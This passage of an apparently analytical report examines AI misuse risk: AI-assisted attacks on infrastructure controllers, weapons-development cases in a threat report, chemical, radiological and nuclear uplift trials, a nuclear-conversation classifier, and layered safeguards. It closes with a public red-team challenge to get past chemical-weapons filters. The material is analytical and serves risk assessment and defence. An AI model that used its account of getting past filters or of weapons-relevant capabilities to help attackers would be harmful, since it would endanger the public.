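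The NCSC thought that basic good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the agents noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future versions might be stealthier. Anthropic's Russian case supports that warning, since the attacker had already automated the work of staying hidden. The attacks the NCSC described may have come mostly from less careful attackers.

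### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they have a large advantage because a software maker can fix a flaw once for all its users. Horne said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

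AI can also help to prevent whole classes of flaw. In formal verification, a programmer proves mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never crashing from a certain kind of memory error. This used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A proof can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, which searching for flaws one at a time does not establish. However, it covers only the stated property, and it won't stop an intruder who has an employee's password.

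Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers would still gain more than defenders, at least in the short term. According to Martin, Chismon's reasoning began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical. Defenders' problems also involve budgets, permissions and people. An attacker can let an agent try a thousand things and lose little if most of them fail. A hospital that lets an agent disconnect suspicious computers may lose access to the computers on a ward. Chismon did not think autonomous defences were mature enough to rely on.

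Slow updating weakens the defenders' main advantage, because a fix protects only those who install it. The fix can also help attackers, who can study it to find the original flaw. Suppose attackers need ten days after an update's release to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes, and a company takes 30 days to install the update. The company is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. The company can close the gap only by updating much sooner.

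Faster discovery makes that harder, because there are more updates to install. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. After the Zero Energy results, the agency advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A large cloud company may manage that, but a small council with old software and one technician probably can't. Some equipment also has to keep running while staff test an update.

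Much of the disagreement is about timing. In *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, the NI Cyber Security Centre expects AI to help attackers in the near term and improve defences later. Futurescot reported that the NCSC has set out a plan in which some AI agents look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems while others detect and contain attacks in real time. If such defences become reliable, they could remove much of the attackers' advantage in speed.

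The evidence from autumn 2026 favours Chismon's view for now. Software makers fixed flaws at record rates, but AI-assisted attacks still rose because attackers went after old weaknesses that organisations had never dealt with. This is weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders in a few years' time, which may always differ between organisations. Those that update quickly could end up safer than they were before AI, while slower ones become easier targets.

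### The withheld cryptography findings

Some weaknesses can't be fixed with an ordinary update. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and shows that a website or software update is genuine. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so even programs that use the affected methods correctly have them.

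The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to "post-quantum" cryptography, a newer set of US standards that use different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Their statement does not name the affected methods. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

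The risk of misuse determined what the companies published, although nobody had misused a model in this case. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker, wait for a fix and then publish the details. That works poorly when the fix requires much of the internet to replace its cryptography, because anyone could use a published method against systems that had not yet switched.

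Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and an organisation with limited money can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Other researchers, including hostile ones, also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies made their discoveries separately within months, so a third developer with a comparable model might well do the same before most organisations have changed their systems.

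## Interference with critical systems

Critical systems are the services and facilities a country can't lose without serious harm to its security, economy or public health. Governments usually call them critical infrastructure and keep official lists. The US list, which dates from 2013, has 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, finance, food and agriculture, government services, health care, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transport, and water. Britain's list is similar but includes space, and in 2024 the government added data centres.

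The listed sectors are broad. Commercial facilities include stadiums and shopping centres, and the water sector includes a water company's payroll computer as well as its pumps. An attack on an organisation in a listed sector may therefore not disrupt any critical service.

Interference differs from a cyber attack because the harm lies in the interrupted service or physical damage, however the attacker causes it. Copying a hospital's files is a cyber attack, but the wards stay open. Cutting the hospital's electricity interferes with a critical system, whether the attacker uses a computer or damages a substation. A cyber attack can also stop a service without reaching the machinery. In May 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, and parts of the south-eastern United States ran short of petrol.

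One failure can also cause others. Waterworks need electricity, many power stations need cooling water, and both rely on communications networks. The damage from a successful attack therefore depends partly on what else relies on the target, which the attacker may not know.

### Office networks and operational technology

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. In a waterworks, for example, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller reads the level in a tank and switches a pump on or off. Staff watch the process on a display and can change its settings. Email, bills and personnel files are on the office network, which a careful operator keeps separate from the control system. An intruder who has taken over the office network still has to find a way into the control system and then understand how the plant works.

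That understanding has been scarce because controllers differ between manufacturers, and so do the plants that use them. An intruder may find a number in a controller's memory and not know whether it is a water level or a pump speed. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports security experts' view that the expertise and effort required had often discouraged hackers. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks says attackers might once have had to obtain the equipment or study its manuals. A language model can now explain the manuals and write the software.

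Many industrial plants also have a separate safety system that shuts the process down in dangerous conditions, such as when the pressure gets too high, whatever the main controls are doing. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion rather than a stoppage may have to defeat both the main controls and the safety system. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but the plant shut down and did not explode.

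These barriers help less when an operator or contractor has connected a controller directly to the internet and protected it with a weak password. An attacker can then skip the office network. Attackers also need little knowledge of the plant if they only want to lock its staff out.

### The 2024 Homeland Security scheme

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published AI guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidelines divide the risks into three categories, shown here with invented examples.

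| Category | Example | Is it misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | A saboteur has an AI agent look for a route to a water company's pumps | Yes |
| Attacks on AI systems | Someone feeds false data to the model that a grid operator uses to forecast demand | Yes |
| Failures in AI design and implementation | The forecasting model misjudges an unusual heatwave, and the operator runs short of power | No |

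Putting AI into infrastructure creates two kinds of danger, since a model may fail by itself or give attackers something new to corrupt. Only attacks involve someone who intends harm. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covers both dangers and also separates threats from other risks by intent, defining a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent".

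Attacks on AI systems fit the usual idea of misuse less well than attacks using AI. Someone who feeds false data to a grid operator's forecasting model deliberately makes an AI system cause harm, but may not need AI to do it. Safeguards on commercial chatbots would not stop this attack, so the grid operator would have to protect its data and check the model's forecasts.

An interrupted service is not enough to establish misuse, because an attack and a design failure can look the same from outside. In the autumn of 2026, outages hit Microsoft services and several US federal agencies. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that officials blamed most of them on technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

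The department wrote its guidelines under Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. No single document appears to have replaced the three-part scheme, but later guidance has added to parts of it. In November 2024 the department set out the responsibilities of AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments. In December 2025 the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI safely in operational technology. The principles mainly concern design failures and attacks on AI systems. In 2026 US agencies have warned about attacks that use AI.

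### Tests on simulated industrial systems

Researchers can't safely let a model attack a working power station, so they use simulations, test equipment or written plans. None of the tests described here interrupted a real service.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude reproduce attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. They gave it ready-made software tools for acting on the network. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. Defenders do such work to test their own protections, but an attacker would save time in the same way. The estimate covers only speed, and the researchers supplied expertise and tools that a novice would lack.

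No frontier model had completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system before May 2026. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Claude Mythos then finished it in about three of ten attempts. The model reportedly completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten. That would fit the belief that industrial systems are harder to attack, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. Two OpenAI models solved a more recent range, Zero Energy, but AISI built it as a company network, so those results don't establish how well the newest models handle industrial equipment.

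Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, published a larger study in October 2026. Its researchers gave ten unnamed models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported these results from 2,520 attempts at a complete plan:

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
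|---|---|
| Best three | Roughly 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The scores ranged widely, so a model's general standing is a poor guide to this ability. A successful plan is also much less than a successful attack. The models didn't have to get into a plant, cope with equipment that behaved unexpectedly or avoid staff, and Frenos gave them target information that a real attacker would have to collect. However, its researchers used simple software to guide the models and thought better software might have raised the scores. Frenos sells protection against such attacks, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test and name the models.

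*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude helped develop ways to attack controllers of the kind water utilities use. This work is closer to real equipment than a written plan is, but it covers only one part of an attack.

### Attacks on utilities and other operators in 2026

The best-documented interruptions in 2026 came from attacks with no reported use of AI. Since at least March, a group affiliated with Iran has disrupted internet-connected controllers in American government facilities, water systems and energy companies, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026). The attackers altered the controllers' programs and falsified what staff saw on their displays. Some of the changes disabled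 alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone noticing. In a few cases, the attackers interrupted operations and caused the victims financial losses.

Attacks on American water systems increased sharply in July. CISA (2026) reported that attackers had locked operators out of controllers or disconnected them, leading to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. TechRadar reported that, according to CISA, over 100 systems were targeted that month, though not all of them may have lost service. Reports pointed to an Iranian group, but the attribution was uncertain. In August, The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. According to Sabin, the shutdown did not affect Britain's wider electricity supply, and the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached had not been made public.

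The use of AI is clear in a campaign that US agencies disclosed that same month. According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), unidentified attackers were using AI-written software, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to read and write data on poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States. Their targets included controllers built for safety functions. The agencies reported no disruption, but thought the attackers were probably testing their methods and preparing to disrupt operations later.

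The agencies judged that AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write such software. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half would take few resources (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

It remains unclear whether the AI-written software played a part in the interruptions and boil-water notices. Sabin reported that the type of device the software targeted had played a key role in the water attacks. But CISA directed locked-out water operators to recovery instructions for controllers made by Rockwell Automation, not Siemens. Several groups or methods may have been involved.

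Criminals have also used AI against an energy company. Anthropic linked the intrusion to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The intruders gained access to the company and claimed that they could control the current from electric-car chargers in customers' homes. That claim is unconfirmed, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic reported no interruption.

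### The FBI warning of 5 December

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had used AI-enabled tools since at least October against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". The tools automate an intrusion from the search for targets to the theft of data, but people still direct the attacks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were.

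Earlier that week, CISA disclosed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. It didn't separate successful break-ins from attempts, which can be far more common. The security firm CrowdStrike counted more than 200 targets in an October campaign that used one of the tools, ARTEX, but found that the attackers had planted malicious software at only nine.

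The two warnings are good evidence that attackers now use AI agents against organisations in these sectors, but weak evidence of interference, because government itself is a listed sector and the steps the FBI described end with stolen data. For example, an agent that copied a police force's files would fit the warning even if it didn't disrupt any emergency calls.

ARTEX began as a free tool for testing security. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A count up to late November found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Security researchers run some of these panels, so this isn't a count of attackers.

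### What state and criminal attackers want

In these cases, the attacks known to have interrupted a service had no reported AI use, while those with documented AI use led to access or stolen data, or had unclear results. This doesn't show that AI is useless for interference, because investigators may not be able to tell whether an attacker had a chatbot's help. AI might also have added little to the water attacks, which needed little skill because many controllers were exposed to the internet. It could help more with an attack that requires detailed knowledge of a plant.

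States may also choose to wait. A government preparing for war gains little by switching off a town's water early, and doing so would reveal its access. The absence of disruption in the Siemens campaign is therefore only modest evidence that the attackers couldn't have caused any. The Iranian-affiliated group shows that some state-linked attackers are willing to act, and the US agencies thought its campaign had escalated because of the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel.

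Criminals usually want money, and stolen records may be enough to get it. They may still threaten a service because its operator can't tolerate a long interruption, or interrupt one by accident. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack can stop it, as Sabin noted. An AI agent that quickly tries many things could make such accidents more common.

### Manual control and recovery

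Operators can limit the damage if they can run the equipment without the compromised computers. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand. This kind of preparation lowers the damage per success in the formula for expected harm. If AI doubled the number of successful attacks but better preparation halved the length of each interruption, the total time without service would stay the same.

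Manual control only works if staff know they need it. An operator whose display shows normal pressure has no reason to send anyone to the pump. This makes the falsified displays and disabled alarms in the Iranian-affiliated campaign especially worrying. Manual control also needs enough trained people. A utility might manage it at one site for a weekend but not at ten sites for a month, and neighbouring utilities may have nobody to lend if they are attacked at the same time.

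Recovery also requires a clean copy of each controller's program. CISA advised operators to keep one, and to disconnect controllers from the internet. It warned that even well-run utilities may have connections they don't know about, such as mobile modems that a supplier installed.

Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to let software automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected computers, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. In a plant, such a response could itself interrupt the service, so the operator has to decide in advance what can safely be cut off.

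Many utilities lack the staff and money for such preparation. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cyber security at water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

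## Development of other dangerous technologies

"Development of dangerous technologies" is the vaguest item on the British list. The glossary in the UK government's 2023 briefing defines "frontier AI" and "mass automation", but not "dangerous technologies".

Other policy documents name the dangerous technologies they cover, but their lists differ. Executive Order 14110 named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and many company policies use the same four. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic added conventional weapons, meaning firearms, missiles, armed drones, bombs and other munitions, and the systems that aim and control them. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) also considers weapons that nobody has invented yet, and suggests AI could one day produce military breakthroughs in space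 or under the sea.

### The 2022 molecule experiment

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons predates ChatGPT. It began when the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to speak about how people might misuse such tools. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the company's scientists as saying that they had never thought about this before.

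*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes an experiment with a company's software that proposes new molecules and normally penalizes those that look toxic. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues had it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their target. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

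Nobody made any of the molecules. Their toxicity was a computer's prediction, so some might be harmless, and others might be impossible to make or too unstable to use. The results included known weapons, which gives the predictions some support, but the team had steered the search towards compounds of that kind. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer drug design, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool and how many candidates the search would produce, but not that the candidates were toxic.

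Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. This objection is about marginal risk, since someone who can't make a known weapon gains little from a list of 40,000 new ones. It is weaker for a skilled chemist who wants a substance that suppliers and inspectors won't recognise. Urbina and colleagues worried about suppliers because they saw few if any checks to stop commercial laboratories from making new, extremely toxic molecules.

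They withheld details of their method, and Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Among other things, the paper recommended that developers offer such models through a controlled online interface and that scientists have a hotline for reporting suspicious work. Ekins credits the paper with increasing discussion of dual use, but he has since asked whether it should have been published at all.

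### Later assessments of chemical weapons

Researchers have studied chemical risks less than biological ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One obstacle is that a scientist who tests whether AI helps people make a chemical weapon might inadvertently break national security law or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often substitute a harmless task, such as making a pharmaceutical. The report also cites experts who think that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out the procedures.

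The same imbalance appears in companies' assessments. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". But the capability tests it summarised for these weapons were all about biology. Anthropic gave chemical weapons lower priority because it thought an attacker would need many separate attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to intervene.

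The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an uplift trial for biological weapons. For chemical weapons, it uses a public set of multiple-choice questions and cautions that a high score doesn't by itself show that a model could help anyone develop or use a weapon.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of people as well as a model. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked 527 non-experts to plan a fictional attack aimed at causing at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, a fictional smuggling operation. One group had only the internet. Another used an unreleased frontier model from the start, and a third made a plan with the internet and revised it the next day with the model. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved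 AI.

The researchers called uplift "material" only if a rating rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans people wrote with the model from scratch and for plans they revised with it. Uplift for chemical weapons did not meet this test, even though the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases. Expert-level advice may add little if people can find the same facts with a search engine, or if their plans fail for other reasons.

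The result doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Each chemical group had only about 45 people, and the model came close to the threshold on the non-scientific parts of revised plans, such as avoiding the police.

### Nuclear and radiological materials

In its February report, Anthropic set aside nuclear and radiological weapons because it thought access to materials was a bigger barrier than knowledge. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large, costly plants that are hard to hide, and governments guard the existing stocks. The basic physics, however, has been public for decades. If a group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the material, even perfect advice on design can't raise its overall chance of success above one in a thousand.

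This reasoning applies best to small groups. A government that already enriches uranium has the material but may lack the engineering knowledge. The distinction between materials and knowledge is also imprecise, because finding a supplier or getting a shipment across a border takes knowledge. Gupta and colleagues tested some of that knowledge in their nuclear scenario, in which a smuggler had to acquire and move nuclear material, and found no meaningful uplift.

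They did find it for radiological weapons, which harm people with radiation or contamination but don't cause a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so suitable material is in more places than bomb fuel, but an attack would do far less damage than a nuclear bomb. By the most cautious of the specialists' average ratings, the radiological plans made with AI had a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 7% to 11% for the other three kinds of weapon.

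These percentages are experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out. The participants only had to describe how they would get the source, so the trial does not show that materials have stopped being the main obstacle. The trial suggests that developers should assess radiological weapons separately from nuclear ones. The developer responded by adding safety training and updating the content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the researchers retested it.

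### The nuclear classifier

Governments keep secret much of the information an AI company needs to block dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop such weapons from spreading elsewhere. The agency began testing Claude in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

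After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that allowed the company to use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, and announced it in August 2025, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The company couldn't show the agency its customers' conversations, so it tested the classifier on more than 300 invented ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

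Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful examples, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all examples correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the examples were harmful. If there were about 300 examples in total, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 3%.

Real conversations have the opposite mix, since nearly everyone who asks about nuclear technology is a student, a patient or someone following the news. Even a low false-alarm rate could therefore mean that most of the people flagged are innocent. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system cleared after looking at several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers,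 who didn't know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier worked well on real traffic but did not give an error rate.

### Six conventional weapons cases

For some conventional weapons, materials are a smaller obstacle. Anyone can buy a small drone, and the software that guides it may be the hard part. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes weapons software as a new form of misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. The report gives six cases, two of which involved buying goods or gathering information rather than designing weapons.

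| Case | What the users wanted | How far they got | Who they appeared to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | A guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and a family of other missiles | They fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed | A weapons cell in the north of the country |
| China, torpedo defence | Approval for a system to intercept torpedoes | A specification, a proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the software | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer |
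| Russia, drones | A swarm of attack drones that could choose targets themselves | Tests in simulation and code running on real circuit boards | A small freelance team |
| China, air defence | Software for planning how to jam radar and suppress air defences | 12 versions of a suite with about 16 modules | A military researcher |
| Russia, procurement | Goods with civilian and military uses | Tender documents and enquiries to suppliers, with one order described as shipped | A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau |
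| China, intelligence | Information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings and a 23-page report for senior officials | The leader of a three-person team |

The Yemeni cell went furthest towards a working weapon. It wanted its ballistic missile to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and its plans included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which travels at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. The cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third checking that code. Anthropic blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests.

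The rocket test failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that it could run without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

The Russian team designed its drones to identify targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It trained the recognition software on footage of fighting in Ukraine. Partway through the Chinese air defence project, the user changed the program's standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Both projects had a clear military purpose, but Anthropic's account does not show either system in use on a battlefield.

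Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that very small teams can now do work that used to take "legions of spies, engineers or hackers". The cases support the claim that this work now takes less labour, but they are weaker evidence that small teams can build what large programmes build, since the only reported field test apparently failed. Claude saved time and staff for the users who developed weapons, but Anthropic noted that they already had relevant expertise and access to hardware.

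Anthropic's simulations suggest that models can help with the software, but that how much they help depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. The company had models write programs to guide a small simulated drone to a vehicle. Claude Opus 5's programs hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80% of launches, while those of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit it in 15%. Across all nine levels of difficulty, the hit rates were 20% and 1.6%, and no model's programs reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged or taking evasive action.

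Anthropic called the results a lower bound because the models had no internet access or help from a human engineer. That seems fair for the software, but a program that works in a simulation could still fail on real hardware or in real weather. The company expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

### Governments and their contractors

CSIS described the misuse discussed at Bletchley as "primarily among non-state actors". Few of the weapons cases fit that description well. The Chinese air defence researcher had links to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, and the torpedo proposal was meant for the Chinese navy. The Russian drone team was freelance but claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. The Yemeni cell worked in the north of the country, much of which the Houthi movement runs as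 a de facto government. This makes the label "non-state" less informative, though it doesn't prove that the cell worked for the Houthis.

People in state programmes may have laboratories, test ranges and colleagues, so they can use advice that would be useless to a lone amateur. If their account is banned, they can turn to their own engineers or another model, though this takes time. The Chinese air defence researcher was already running a second model on an internal network. A ban might therefore end an amateur's project but is likely only to delay a state programme.

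It is also harder to say that they intend harm. A system that intercepts torpedoes protects ships and their crews, and most governments regard developing one as ordinary defence work. Anthropic prohibits weapons development in its usage policy and doesn't offer Claude in China, so the project broke its rules. But the company also supplies people with US security clearances with a version of Claude that lacks the filters it applies to the public. Its judgement of misuse therefore depends partly on which government a user works for. That may be a reasonable policy for an American company, but other governments are unlikely to accept it as a neutral definition of misuse.

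### What makes a technology count

Anthropic explained in its February risk report how it chooses which threats to study most closely. It looks for threats that are reasonably likely to cause great damage and to which AI clearly contributes something that other technology doesn't already provide. It gives lower priority to kinds of attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. It also considers whether an attack would come without warning.

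When applied to weapons, these criteria emphasize severity and whether AI can supply scarce expertise. It also matters whether governments can control the physical inputs, because a model that gives away knowledge does less harm if they can.

| Technology | Potential severity | Expertise AI might supply | Control of physical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Many deaths, but a catastrophe would probably take repeated attacks | Chemistry and planning | Partial, and weaker for new molecules |
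| Radiological weapons | Much lower than for nuclear weapons | Planning | Partial, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources |
| Nuclear weapons | Extreme | Engineering and procurement | Strong |
| Long-range missiles | High, depending on what they carry | Guidance software | Moderate, because large rockets need special parts and test sites |
| Small armed drones | Usually low for each drone, higher for a swarm | Guidance software | Weak, because the parts are consumer goods |

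Comparing these technologies requires considering both how destructive they are and how much AI changes the risk from them. Nuclear weapons are by far the most destructive, but AI may change the risk from them least because the inputs are so hard to get. AI could do more to spread small drones, though each drone can kill far fewer people.

A list this open could cover ordinary engineering. The same code keeps armed drones and camera drones level, and a program that designs medicines can design poisons if its aim is reversed. Anthropic found that the Russian procurement manager's requests, such as asking for quotes and looking up suppliers, seemed "individually mundane". Of the nine accounts it linked to the Russian drone team, eight had done only ordinary freelance work. A company that treated every such request as weapons development would lose many honest customers.

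The usual reply is that explicit criteria keep the list short. Gupta and colleagues' threshold of at least 100 casualties, for example, would exclude a drone carrying a single grenade. In February, Anthropic used its own criteria to list four priority threats, none of which were conventional weapons. The company forbids a much wider range of weapons work in its usage policy, and it recently added classifiers to detect requests about weapons development and high-yield explosives. The two lists can differ because a ban can be broad if the company enforces it with some judgement, while expensive trials and strict security make sense only for the worst threats.

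The reply works for deciding which technologies to study, but it doesn't identify which customers are building weapons, because a request for flight software may not show what kind of vehicle the software will control.

Criteria are also less useful for weapons that don't exist yet, because there is no history to compare them with. Anthropic still included new chemical and biological weapons among its four priorities because such a weapon might do far more damage than COVID-19. It rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It also included AI that automates research, partly because rapid progress in a technical field could upset the balance of power between countries. These concerns are plausible, but they rest on judgement rather than tests of any particular weapon, so another company could reasonably use the same criteria to choose a different list.

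## How access and safeguards change the risk

The risk from a model's dangerous capability depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place. The model can make an attack more likely only if someone who intends harm can reach it and get useful help from it, and safeguards may stop them at either point.

Analysts therefore distinguish the risk before safeguards from residual risk, the risk that remains with them in place. In the earlier invented example, attacks did $10 million of damage a year without a new model and $30 million with it. If safeguards deny the model's help to nine in ten of the attackers who would have used it, and those blocked are typical of the group, the model adds about $2 million a year instead of $20 million, and the total falls to about $12 million. Perfect safeguards would still leave the original $10 million, because people were already attempting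 the attack without the model. The residual risk could be well above $12 million if the attackers who get through are mostly professionals.

Developers need figures for both the risk before safeguards, which indicates what a thief with a stolen copy of the model could do, and the residual risk, which is what the public faces as long as the safeguards work.

### The layers

Developers usually combine several safeguards, and some of them depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

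| Layer | What it does | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training choices | Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or teach it to refuse | They remain at first, but users can retrain the model |
| Filters | Block harmful requests and answers | They work only if the person running the model keeps them |
| Monitoring and bans | Find suspicious users and remove them | The developer loses both |
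| Verified access | Reserves risky functions for vetted customers | It ends |
| Protection of the weights | Stops thieves from copying the model | It no longer matters |
| Barriers outside the model | Control materials, screen orders and repair vulnerable systems | They remain |

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company combined most of these layers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its filters are language models that check requests and answers as they appear and block the dangerous ones. Slower, more powerful programs later search conversations for attempts to get past the filters. Anthropic manually vets customers who need answers that the filters would block, checking that the organisation is legitimate and keeps its information secure. The company also pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a general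 way past the filters, and it expected to be able to fix many weaknesses within ten days.

Other barriers don't depend on any AI company. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, works equally well whether the buyer consulted Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also said that cloud companies can help by protecting the model weights they store, and that websites that distribute models can help by setting terms of use and reporting misuse.

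Several imperfect layers can give strong protection if they fail independently. Three layers that each stop 80% of attempts would together let through 0.8%, but if one fault disabled two of them, 20% would get through.

### Evidence that safeguards work

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the new filters in a public challenge before introducing them. Participants tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they spent an estimated average of 50 hours each. On seven of the eight questions, the answers participants got were less detailed on average than those of a model without safeguards, though Anthropic thought this was largely because participants moved on once an answer was good enough to pass.

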